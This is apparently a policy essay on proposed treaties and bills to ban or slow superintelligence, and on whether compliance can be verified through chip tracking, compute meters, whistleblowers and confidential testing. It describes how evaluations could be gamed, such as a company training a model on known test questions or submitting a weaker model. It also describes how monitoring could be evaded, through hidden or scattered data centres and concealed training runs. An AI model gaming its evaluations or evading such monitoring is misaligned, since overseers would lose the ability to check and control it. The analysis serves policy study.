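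Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill and that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

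The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* says in one clause that the bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, cooperation with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The summary does not mention how the United States would verify those agreements. If Congress passed the bill, the domestic ban would be a unilateral commitment. American companies would have to stop even if China refused to negotiate, and a later treaty would still need the Senate's advice and consent.

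The sponsors' definition of superintelligence could cause difficulties in a treaty. According to their press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system qualifies if it exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or if it could destroy or disempower humanity. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a much higher threshold than the first criterion, describing systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Suppose a new model is better than people at mathematics, programming and most office work but poor at planning over several months. Prosecutors could argue under the bill that the company had already built superintelligence, even though the model would not meet the Statement's description. Two governments with complete access to the model could disagree in the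 same way, and further inspection would not settle the matter.

Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session of Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that legislators have not agreed on which ideas to include in a final law. The leading proposals are mostly domestic measures, such as safety standards, independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting.

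### The British bill and the Manchester Compact

In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on September 8, 2026, under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher introduce a bill with a brief speech. The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

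Their letter, which the campaign group ControlAI published, asked the government to support Sobel's bill and to pursue an international agreement. Britain would do the latter by building "a coalition of the willing" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. A politician could favour the diplomacy without supporting an immediate ban at home, but the signatures do not show which signatories did.

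The government rejected the bill as the wrong approach. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on November 13. Five days later, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would lead the first Commons debate on the subject, so Sobel's bill was probably not debated on November 13. Without the government's support, a bill of this kind has very little chance of becoming law.

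Burnham has since taken up the diplomatic half of the request. On November 30, he told a committee of MPs that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The summit is planned for November 27–28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: humans should be able to control AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public.

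The third aim is a form of verification, but it applies to companies rather than states. An expert who examines a laboratory's safety procedures can tell its government whether the company is behaving responsibly. Other governments would learn something only if they could see the results and trusted the expert, and the examinations would not cover a secret state programme. The aims also include no ban on superintelligence or limit on training.

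If the compact is a political commitment, as G20 declarations normally are, Burnham will not need to lay it before Parliament. Trump is likely to be a greater obstacle, because the G20 works by consensus and he has dismissed international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The table compares the main appeals and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

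| Appeal or proposal | International agreement | Verification | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Wanted by the end of 2026 | Demanded | Target almost certain to be missed |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 71,390 signatures by July |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | International effort to develop tools | Left open | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
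| Van Hollen letter | Formal agreement with China | Demanded | US and China agreed only on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | US policy would be to pursue agreements | Absent from the sponsors' summary | Expires in January unless passed |
| Sobel's bill and the letter to Burnham | Letter asks for one through the G20 | None reported | Government opposes the bill |
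| Manchester Compact | G20 agreement in November 2027 | Independent checks on companies | British proposal |

### What the polls measure

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans with its Statement. According to Hardin's summary, 5% of respondents supported the current unregulated development of AI, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because it counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent, including people with no opinion.

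Hardin does not give the exact questions, and the available summaries differ in ways that could matter. A comment under plex's (2025) forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* describes the status quo as "fast, unregulated development" and the condition for superintelligence as proof rather than scientific agreement. Some people might welcome fast development but want it regulated, and proof is a harder test than scientific agreement.

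A September 2026 AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press, which quotes only those two words of the questionnaire. The match with the earlier poll's 64% is a coincidence, since that figure concerned a condition for building superintelligence and this one concerns the speed of AI development in general.

Neither result measures support for a treaty. A respondent who thinks AI is developing too fast may still oppose a US slowdown while China continues. A pollster measuring support for an agreement without verification would have to ask whether the United States should accept a limit even if it could not check China's compliance. Support would probably be lower than for a general promise of safety.

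### The votes a treaty would need

By Wiblin's count, an AI treaty would need votes from 11 of the 44 Republicans in the Senate that meets in January 2027, even if every Democrat supported it.

Supporters need 11 Republican votes if every Democrat votes for the treaty, and one more for each Democrat who votes against it. This matters particularly for a treaty without verification, because the Democrats most interested in an agreement with China have asked for verification. If ten Democrats voted against a treaty because it lacked verification, it would need 21 Republicans, almost half of the party's senators.

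Absences would help slightly, since only the senators present count. With the votes of all 56 Democrats and no Republicans, the treaty would pass only if at least 16 Republicans were absent, leaving at most 84 senators present. Republicans could therefore help the treaty by staying away instead of voting for it, but more of them would have to do so.

The Associated Press reports that some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing measures to slow AI development. These Republicans might support a treaty, though a senator who would restrain American companies by law might still object to a treaty that bound those companies if China's compliance could not be checked. No Republican signed Van Hollen's letter, which asked for much less than a treaty and included the demand for verification.

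## The case for refusing AI treaties that cannot be verified

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the fullest argument for refusing any unverifiable AI treaty. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the American defence think tank that published the essay in July, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Before the Trump–Xi summit in May, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, advised Washington in *AI Dialogue with China* to talk to China but sign nothing.

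Opponents of unverifiable AI treaties argue that a government could break a limit on AI development without its rivals noticing, and that the violation could give it a decisive advantage. They say the United States would keep its promise because its courts would enforce it, whereas the Chinese government could ignore its own promise. They conclude that a limit nobody can verify would bind only the honest party and leave it falsely confident that it was safe.

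### Whether anyone would notice a violation

Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief or draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector's inventory would look the same in either case. Naval negotiators could limit the tonnage of battleships, but the R Street Institute sees no equivalent measure for AI. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a permitted research programme looks just like a prohibited one. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, also thinks that an agreement would be impossible to verify at present. He was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia before he led AI policy towards China at the National Security Council.

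The phishing example shows that it is hard to check how people use a model, but a limit on training would not require that, and a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss ways to verify claims about AI through oversight, technical proofs and the computing infrastructure. They acknowledge that these methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The sceptics are therefore probably right about what governments could verify today, but they have not shown that verification will remain impossible. According to a footnote in Dodge and Hochberg's essay, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section with their main verification argument, which they then edited. That section does not examine any proposed method in detail.

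Dodge and Hochberg's preferred policy is also hard to reconcile with their claim that computing power cannot be inspected or capped. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, cloud computing and manufacturing tools, and to extend the controls to chips already in circulation. To enforce this, a government would need to know where the chips were, which is much of what a treaty verifier would need to know. Dodge and Hochberg admit that the existing controls leak. Singapore has charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers that contained restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. These leaks are a good reason to doubt both a treaty on computing power and the export controls proposed in its place.

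### Whether cheating would bring a decisive advantage

The main fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Many researchers believe the first company to master it could pull so far ahead that competitors never catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying "it's game over" if America does not win in AI. If that is right, a single successful violation of a treaty could outweigh years of compliance.

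However, the country in the lead has some protection. McGuire puts China eight months behind the United States. If both countries agreed to stop training more capable models and China secretly continued at its present pace, it would need about eight months to match the best American model and longer to gain a decisive advantage. In the inequality for effective verification, *D* + *R* < *B*, *B* would therefore be longer than eight months, and the United States would have at least that long to notice the violation and respond. A hidden American programme would start with the lead, so on this measure China has more to fear from an unverified freeze. The United States would lose this protection if McGuire's estimate were badly wrong, if China stole the best American model, or if American laboratories lost the staff and equipment they needed to resume.

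The winner of a race might also be unable to control what it had built. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warn that the competition could drive humanity "off a cliff". Emily Otto, writing in *AI Safety* (2026), by Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, argues that under recursive self-improvement, either country's imprecise instructions would lead to disaster, leaving it frantically trying to stop the process. Other dangers do not depend on who is ahead. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, is sceptical of full treaties but considers doing nothing even worse, because a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou.

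The risks of racing are a good reason to want both sides to stop, but a weaker reason to sign an unverified treaty, because an American promise to stop would not protect against an uncontrollable system that China built in secret. The risks support such a treaty mainly if each government expects the other to fear the same disaster, which depends on what each thinks it would gain or lose by racing.

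### Why a limit might bind only one side

Dodge and Hochberg's most distinctive argument is that the United States and China would not comply equally with a treaty. They think American companies would more or less obey it because of the rule of law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They accuse China of doing the same with trade agreements, using foreign markets where courts enforce the rules while protecting its own market from enforcement.

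American courts could enforce a treaty limit against a company only if the treaty took effect directly as domestic law or Congress passed legislation to implement it. If either happened, American leaders would face much stronger domestic checks than Chinese leaders. A company could challenge in court how the government applied the limit, and a president who wanted to cheat would need engineers, executives and probably some members of Congress to stay silent.

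But open societies also leak technology. In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, or train cheaper models on their outputs. The FBI and the National Security Agency made a similar accusation against Chinese laboratories in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Dodge and Hochberg themselves think that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained a model on Western outputs. If Chinese laboratories depend on American progress, an American pause would slow them too, even if China broke the treaty. Refusing the treaty would also do little to keep American advances within the United States.

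A government also doesn't need independent courts to keep a promise that serves its interests. If the Party leadership wanted a limit, its power over Chinese companies would help it impose one. In September, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, warned that runaway AI could threaten Party control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the warning reflected private thinking in Xi's government. But Chen did not mention AI talks with the United States, and he accused "certain countries" of being able to mass-produce cyber weapons with American models. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, called it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want to negotiate a solution. Fear of losing control gives China a reason to restrain its laboratories, but it does not show that Beijing would accept the same limit as Washington or keep to that limit when China was behind.

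### False assurance

The R Street Institute supports its warning with two historical cases. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. When Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, the others had spent years designing their navies around limits Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building a huge weapons programme. R Street considers the Soviet case worse because the countries that complied had no warning of the defection.

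Dodge and Hochberg add that a government that gives up a weapon learns less about it, while a rival that cheats keeps learning. This is a serious concern for AI, because American researchers who had never trained a prohibited model might not recognize the signs that China had one, or know how to defend against it. They also believe that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, which the treaty might have prevented the United States from building.

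Verification would not have solved all these problems. Japan left openly, so inspectors would have had nothing to reveal. Dodge and Hochberg cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but they say the other parties knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. Both cases count against any treaty that its parties can leave or fail to enforce, even one with excellent inspections.

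The Soviet case is the relevant one for a treaty without verification, but a secret programme would be just as secret if there were no treaty. The treaty changes how the other side behaves. A government could sign a limit, assume that its rival might cheat, and keep investing in intelligence and defences. But a legislature that believes the treaty has solved the problem may fund less of both. Supporters could reduce this risk by describing the treaty's weaknesses honestly, although that would make it harder to win votes.

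### Who would accept a verified treaty?

Better verification would satisfy only some of the people who make these arguments. McGuire opposes an agreement now but wants to create the conditions for one later. He would tighten export controls until the American lead grew from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China would then have more reason to accept modest limits on both sides. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American AI would detect cheating. The Democratic senators who asked Trump to negotiate with China wanted technological verification of the terms, so they too would presumably accept a limit that inspectors could check.

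Dodge and Hochberg and R Street would oppose limits on AI even if compliance could be verified, so the lack of verification gives them an additional reason to refuse. Dodge and Hochberg call the question of whether to control AI a "category error" and want the United States to develop it as quickly as possible while denying it to rivals. Their strategy may also be temporary, because they cite estimates that Western control of key technologies has a half-life of only five to ten years. R Street warns negotiators to avoid "verifiable metrics" as well as binding commitments, because it believes any limit on American companies would let other countries catch up.

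Members of the Trump administration hold both kinds of objection. The Los Angeles Times reported that in September top officials doubted any agreement with China could be credibly enforced or verified, and that the president's team was divided over whether to negotiate at all. The newspaper did not name the officials, so it is difficult to tell whether inspections would change their minds.

The administration has publicly given different reasons. Axios (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the US rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) repeated the rejection and objected to bureaucracy, central control and the loss of national self-determination, but did not mention verification.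 According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration also doubts that AI poses existential risks serious enough to justify global rules, and has made countering Chinese influence in international bodies a policy goal.

President Trump went further at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" ("SI" here means AI in general), according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). "Globalist regulation" might refer only to international bodies, but "anything to control or stifle" would also cover a verified treaty with China. However, his administration accepts some promises that it cannot check. In Shenzhen, he and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though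 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding did not appear in any written statement.

### Beijing's distrust of American limits

Chinese officials also have doubts. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that they naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". People who attended the two countries' 2024 talks in Switzerland recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls.

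China has reason to be suspicious of a freeze, because it would preserve the American lead. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global slowdown in September 2026, he also advocated blocking sales of chip-making equipment to China. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese state media denounced the proposed slowdown as a ploy to delay China's AI development. China is also wary of rules that would not apply to American companies, and wants an equal say in what counts as a threat.

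Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically stronger power. Memories of the 19th-century "unequal treaties" have made Chinese officials wary of deals that could lock the country into second-tier status. McGuire reports that leading military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. China acted on similar reasoning when it rejected the first Trump administration's proposal for nuclear limits that would also include Russia. Carnegie Endowment (2020) identified the huge gap in capability as one underlying obstacle.

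These accounts conflict with Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China strongly prefers AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. McGuire thinks China is extremely unlikely to accept meaningful limits, because it is behind and wants to catch up. The record of direct talks fits McGuire's view better, since a government that planned to ignore a limit would have less reason to resist one. But Chinese diplomats have also floated a pause in AI development and promoted global rules, according to *MAD problem*. China may find it much easier to accept general principles at the United Nations than a detailed agreement with Washington.

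It is unclear whether McGuire's plan to widen the American lead would overcome this distrust. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China has become more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind, which supports the plan. Zhao's account suggests the opposite, because a larger gap would make a limit look even more like an unequal treaty. The inspections that would reassure Washington could also add to China's suspicion, since some there already fear that sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain the country's technical secrets.

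## The case for building verification before ratifying

Many people who want a treaty on frontier AI would not ratify one yet. They agree with the sceptics that governments can check very little today, but they expect this to change and want to build verification first. A strict version of this view would delay any treaty until inspectors were ready, while a looser one would allow an earlier treaty limited to promises that the other side could check. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of earlier security agreements, concludes that AI agreements will need robust verification and may require on-site inspections.

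*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, argues that better verification makes new agreements possible. Near the end of the Cold War, for example, new ways of checking missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union conclude their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. The report argues that governments could already verify some AI agreements, such as a jointly funded project, but not rules about what data centres compute.

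### A cap on large training runs

The most detailed proposal for a cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations (individual calculations performed by chips) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. This limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

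A cap on computation is an example of a treaty limit chosen because inspectors can check it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that a treaty would ideally restrict dangerous AI directly, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write such a rule. The amount of computation is only a rough substitute for a direct measure of danger, but inspectors can at least count it.

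To enforce the cap, governments would first have to find the chips. They can start without the other side's help, using satellite images and a site's power supply to estimate how many chips it could run. They can then compare the estimate with sales records, company announcements and intelligence. If a site uses far more power than its stated purpose explains, inspectors can ask to see it.

Satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites work best against a government that is not trying hard to hide. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat them only as supplements in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND. A government could put a data centre underground or underwater, or spread a training run over many small sites.

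The next task is to keep track of new chips. Only a few companies can make advanced ones, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and then check random samples until the owners destroyed them. Chips already in use are harder to track. One estimate puts Nvidia's shipments of data-centre chips at nearly four million in 2023 alone, and nobody was registering them this way. The MIRI draft would have police and intelligence agencies trace them. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

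Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues describe a procedure that combines three checks:

1. The owner declares each large job, including the code, the data and the model that came out of it.
2. Inspectors pick random stretches of the job, run them again on chips they trust, and compare the results with snapshots that the owner saved along the way.
3. Meters outside the chips record how long they were active. Inspectors compare this with the time that the declared jobs should have taken.

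The third check is to calculate how many chip-hours the declared jobs account for. This is *N* / (*P* × *u*), where *N* is the number of operations in the declared jobs, *P* is the most operations that one chip can perform in an hour, and *u* is the share of that maximum that an efficient job achieves. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, and an efficient job achieves half of that. If the owner declares 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the declared jobs account for six million chip-hours. The remaining 1.2 million would be enough for about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than twice the MIRI limit.

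The owner may have hidden a training run in that gap, or its engineers may just have written slow code. Chips can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their capacity, so honest owners would often struggle to account for their chips' hours.

Better recording hardware could narrow the gap. Inspectors could attach network taps to copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, then check that the sample fits the declared job. Or manufacturers could build the recorder into the chip. The chip would start only with approved software and would sign a certificate stating which code and data produced each result.

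Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months. At the speed assumed above, 2,000 chips running for three months would perform about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, eight times the MIRI limit. Two hundred chips, costing about $6 million, could reach the limit in four months. A violator using so few chips might well escape notice. This might be tolerable under the American standard of effective verification, because a model of that size would not give anyone a decisive advantage today.

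*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers how inspectors could let data centres run existing models while preventing them from training new ones. Its author would be confident in this approach only if inspectors could account for more than 95% of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so closely that almost no hidden data could get through. The author knows of no prototype that meets any of these thresholds. Even the first would leave considerable room for cheating, since 5% of a data centre with 100,000 chips is 5,000 chips, which could reach the MIRI limit in about five days.

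### A ban on superintelligence research

The MIRI draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms could get round a cap on computation. Outsiders can observe much less of this research than of computation, since a new algorithm may begin as an idea shared by two colleagues and need only small experiments, which do not show up in satellite images or on an electricity meter.

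The draft relies mainly on monitoring researchers. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to follow their work through intelligence and interviews. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods from an approved list, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

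Whistleblowers could matter more than either. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors. If many employees visited, the employer would find it harder to tell who had reported something. Inspectors would ask each employee whether the employer's declarations matched what they had seen. The two governments would agree in advance which questions were allowed, so that the interviews could not be used to steal technology. Money or asylum could encourage people to come forward.

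Large projects involve many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. But a government that wanted to cheat would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. An engineer who considered reporting the violation would have to trust a government that was already breaking the treaty to honor its whistleblower protections.

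AI may weaken this method further, because as AI systems do more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people who could expose it. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that work as engineers to report violations, though the people in charge could remove that behaviour. A research ban could probably deter a large, open programme, but I doubt a small, secret one would be caught.

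### A duty to test models before release

Anyone can see that a company has released a model, and can query it. Confirming that the company tested the same model beforehand is much harder, because the company could submit a weaker version for the test and then release a stronger one.

Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips, could prevent this by letting two parties run a program on their private data without revealing it to each other. The company supplies the model, the inspectors supply their tests, and both examine the program that will run the tests on the model. Only the result comes out. The chip also confirms which model it tested, so inspectors can later check that the company is selling the same one. The tests need protection too, because they may contain dangerous biological knowledge, and a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass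 them.

A British government institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have already tried this kind of exchange. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks their approach could work at scale today for commercial models. He would not rely on it against the United States or China, because the manufacturers did not design it to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

For more sensitive models, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard. When a company trains or runs a model, its hardware would produce a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. The company would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where a matching code would prove it was the original. The centre would then run the tests and release only the result.

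Inspectors could be certain that a model had passed a secure test without knowing whether it was safe, because the test itself could be bad. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A requirement that applies only before release would also miss a model that a laboratory or an intelligence agency kept for its own use.

### Human control of military decisions

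In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders accepted in principle that AI should not control nuclear launches. VOA reported that Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding on military decisions in Shenzhen in November 2026, but it was never put in writing. Human control is the hardest of the four promises to verify. Outsiders can read a country's military doctrine and watch its exercises, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.

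Few armed forces would show a rival their records of who approved each strike, because these would reveal how they communicate and choose targets. Even if shared, the records would prove little, because an officer who approves a target every few seconds is technically involved but may have no real chance to refuse. Counting chips does not help either, since small AI systems are often enough for narrow military tasks.

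Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious work. They judge that rules on data centres can't be verified today but could be after the same five years of work. Anyone who insists on verification before ratification would probably have to leave human control of AI weapons to political commitments.

### Readiness and cost

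The table shows how soon the main methods could be ready and what limits each one. It draws on the two 2025 reports and Harack's later article.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and visits to suspicious sites | Available now | Can miss hidden or scattered data centres |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Could start at short notice | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
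| Confidential computing on existing chips | Usable for commercial models | A great power could probably break it |
| Meters and network taps outside the chips | Months at best | Unsolved technical problems; may need millions of devices |
| New security features inside chips | Several years | May require replacing existing chips |

Harack and colleagues estimate that, with a focused effort, governments might design, build and install devices outside the chips within months. This looks optimistic. They acknowledge that many questions about the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are unanswered, and Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. "A few years" is a more plausible estimate for a complete system.

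Replacing chips that inspectors could not trust would be the most expensive option. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Verification research has received very little by comparison. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading type of verification hardware, and another $2–10 million expected in 2025 for this and related work.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that verification does not require new hardware. It proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors would not find a secret government programme at a site they did not know about, but according to the MIRI draft, it is unlikely that any large secret facility existed in late 2025. If so, auditors could have covered most of the frontier at that time. That would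 no longer be true if governments began to build such facilities.

### Falling computing needs

According to the MIRI draft, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If this continued, the run that took 200 chips in the earlier example would need about 67 after one year and 22 after two. During the third year it would fit on the 16 chips that anyone could keep without monitoring, and after five years one chip would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years' worth of savings on its own.

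Governments could lower the cap every year to compensate, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. The draft calls this morally undesirable and doubts that it is possible. It relies on the research ban to stop the savings. The cap would therefore last only as long as the research ban worked, and the ban is harder to verify than the cap.

Baker and colleagues would use verification to supervise the most advanced models, so that governments had time to prepare defences before others could build equivalent models cheaply. They do not think verification could hold back a given capability indefinitely. Their aim is more realistic than that, but it would disappoint anyone who wants a treaty to prevent superintelligence for decades.

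### The secrets that inspectors would see

Inspecting a data centre is riskier for the host than counting its missiles, because a rival could copy a finished model. Even a simple network tap could contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same simple devices, examine random samples of them, and keep them disconnected from the internet. Inspectors would read the results on site, accompanied by the host.

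These precautions would help with simple devices, but much less with the chips themselves. An advanced chip is so complex that nobody can check its whole structure without destroying it. China would have to trust that Nvidia had not hidden anything in its chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei.

Giving auditors full access to the companies is possible now, but it exposes more secrets than any other method. The neutral data centre would expose very little, but nobody has built one. A government that wants both strong verification and strong secrecy therefore has the most reason to wait before ratifying.

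### What waiting would cost

Waiting to ratify makes sense only if verification improves faster than the danger grows. Verification is effective when *D* + *R* < *B*, where *D* is the time a violation could go unnoticed, *R* is the time a response takes, and *B* is the time a violator needs to gain a decisive advantage. Better inspections shorten *D*, but faster AI progress may shorten *B*. With six months to detect a violation, four to respond and eight to a decisive advantage, the imagined treaty missed the standard by two months. If several years of work cut detection to three months while AI progress cut the time to a decisive advantage to six, and a response still took four, the treaty would miss it by one month.

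The MIRI draft adds that verification gets harder with time. Chips spread to more places, and governments may start to hide them. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors must also control every data centre that could run it, which is much more intrusive than preventing the training run. Nobody can reliably predict when that will happen, so if a government waits for perfect inspections, the model it wanted to prevent may already exist by then.

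Those who want verification built before ratification can reply that governments don't need a treaty to start building it. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures together. Harack and colleagues propose that governments track chips now and keep AI data centres away from military equipment, so that later inspections would reveal less. The MIRI draft also includes a staged plan that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures.

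Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would lower the standard instead. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, considers perfect verification impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that compliance becomes the better choice. She proposes that governments agree on warning signs, such as AI doing much more of the research on new AI, and slow or pause specified work when they appear. This would avoid an argument over a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. However, some of these signs would appear first inside a laboratory, and rival governments do not yet have the access needed to see them there.

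It would still be difficult to decide when verification is good enough. No method will be perfect, so a treaty's opponents can always ask for another year of research and sound reasonable. Supporters could make such delays harder to justify by agreeing beforehand on what a trial must achieve, for instance that inspectors find a hidden training run of a certain size within three months. If the inspectors passed, senators who had cited verification as their reason for waiting would have to vote for the treaty or find another reason to oppose it.

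## The case for committing first and adding verification later

Governments could also ratify a commitment now, such as a one-sentence ban on superintelligence, and negotiate verification later. They would accept the risk of undetected cheating to avoid what they see as a greater risk, that somebody builds an uncontrollable system before verification is ready. Few people defend this position outright, and most advocates of a quick agreement also want verification.

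### What the advocates say about verification

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that a deal between the United States and China would not be hard. "This is like a one-page document," he said, according to Hindustan Times. *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026) gives the terms Altman had in mind. The two countries would agree on rules for development, testing and monitoring that everyone must meet before going further. Both governments, or an international body, would oversee this to make sure that neither country broke the rules or pulled far ahead.

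Altman therefore wants an agreement that is short but verified. A single page could include a promise of oversight, but it would have little room to explain how inspectors would count chips or examine a model. If governments ratified the page before settling those procedures, they would in practice be committing first and adding verification later, even if Altman did not intend that.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence urgently. In an essay for Persuasion, he calls for a "trust but verify" regime like those for nuclear weapons. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* proposes agreements between pairs of countries, backed by deterrence, with the West's control over chips as the means of verification. Control over chips is mainly a means of enforcement, because a government has to discover a violation before it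 can cut off the violator's supply. Miotti clearly wants checks, but his 2023 proposal for a cap on computation came closer to committing first, since the agency to enforce it would have been set up later.

In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour peer and former British minister, argues that earlier treaties made the world safer despite their imperfections. He does not mention verification, but one of his two main examples, the Chemical Weapons Convention, has inspectors. The other is a nuclear treaty of the 1980s, presumably the intermediate-range missile treaty, which also had them. It is unclear whether he would ratify a moratorium without inspectors.

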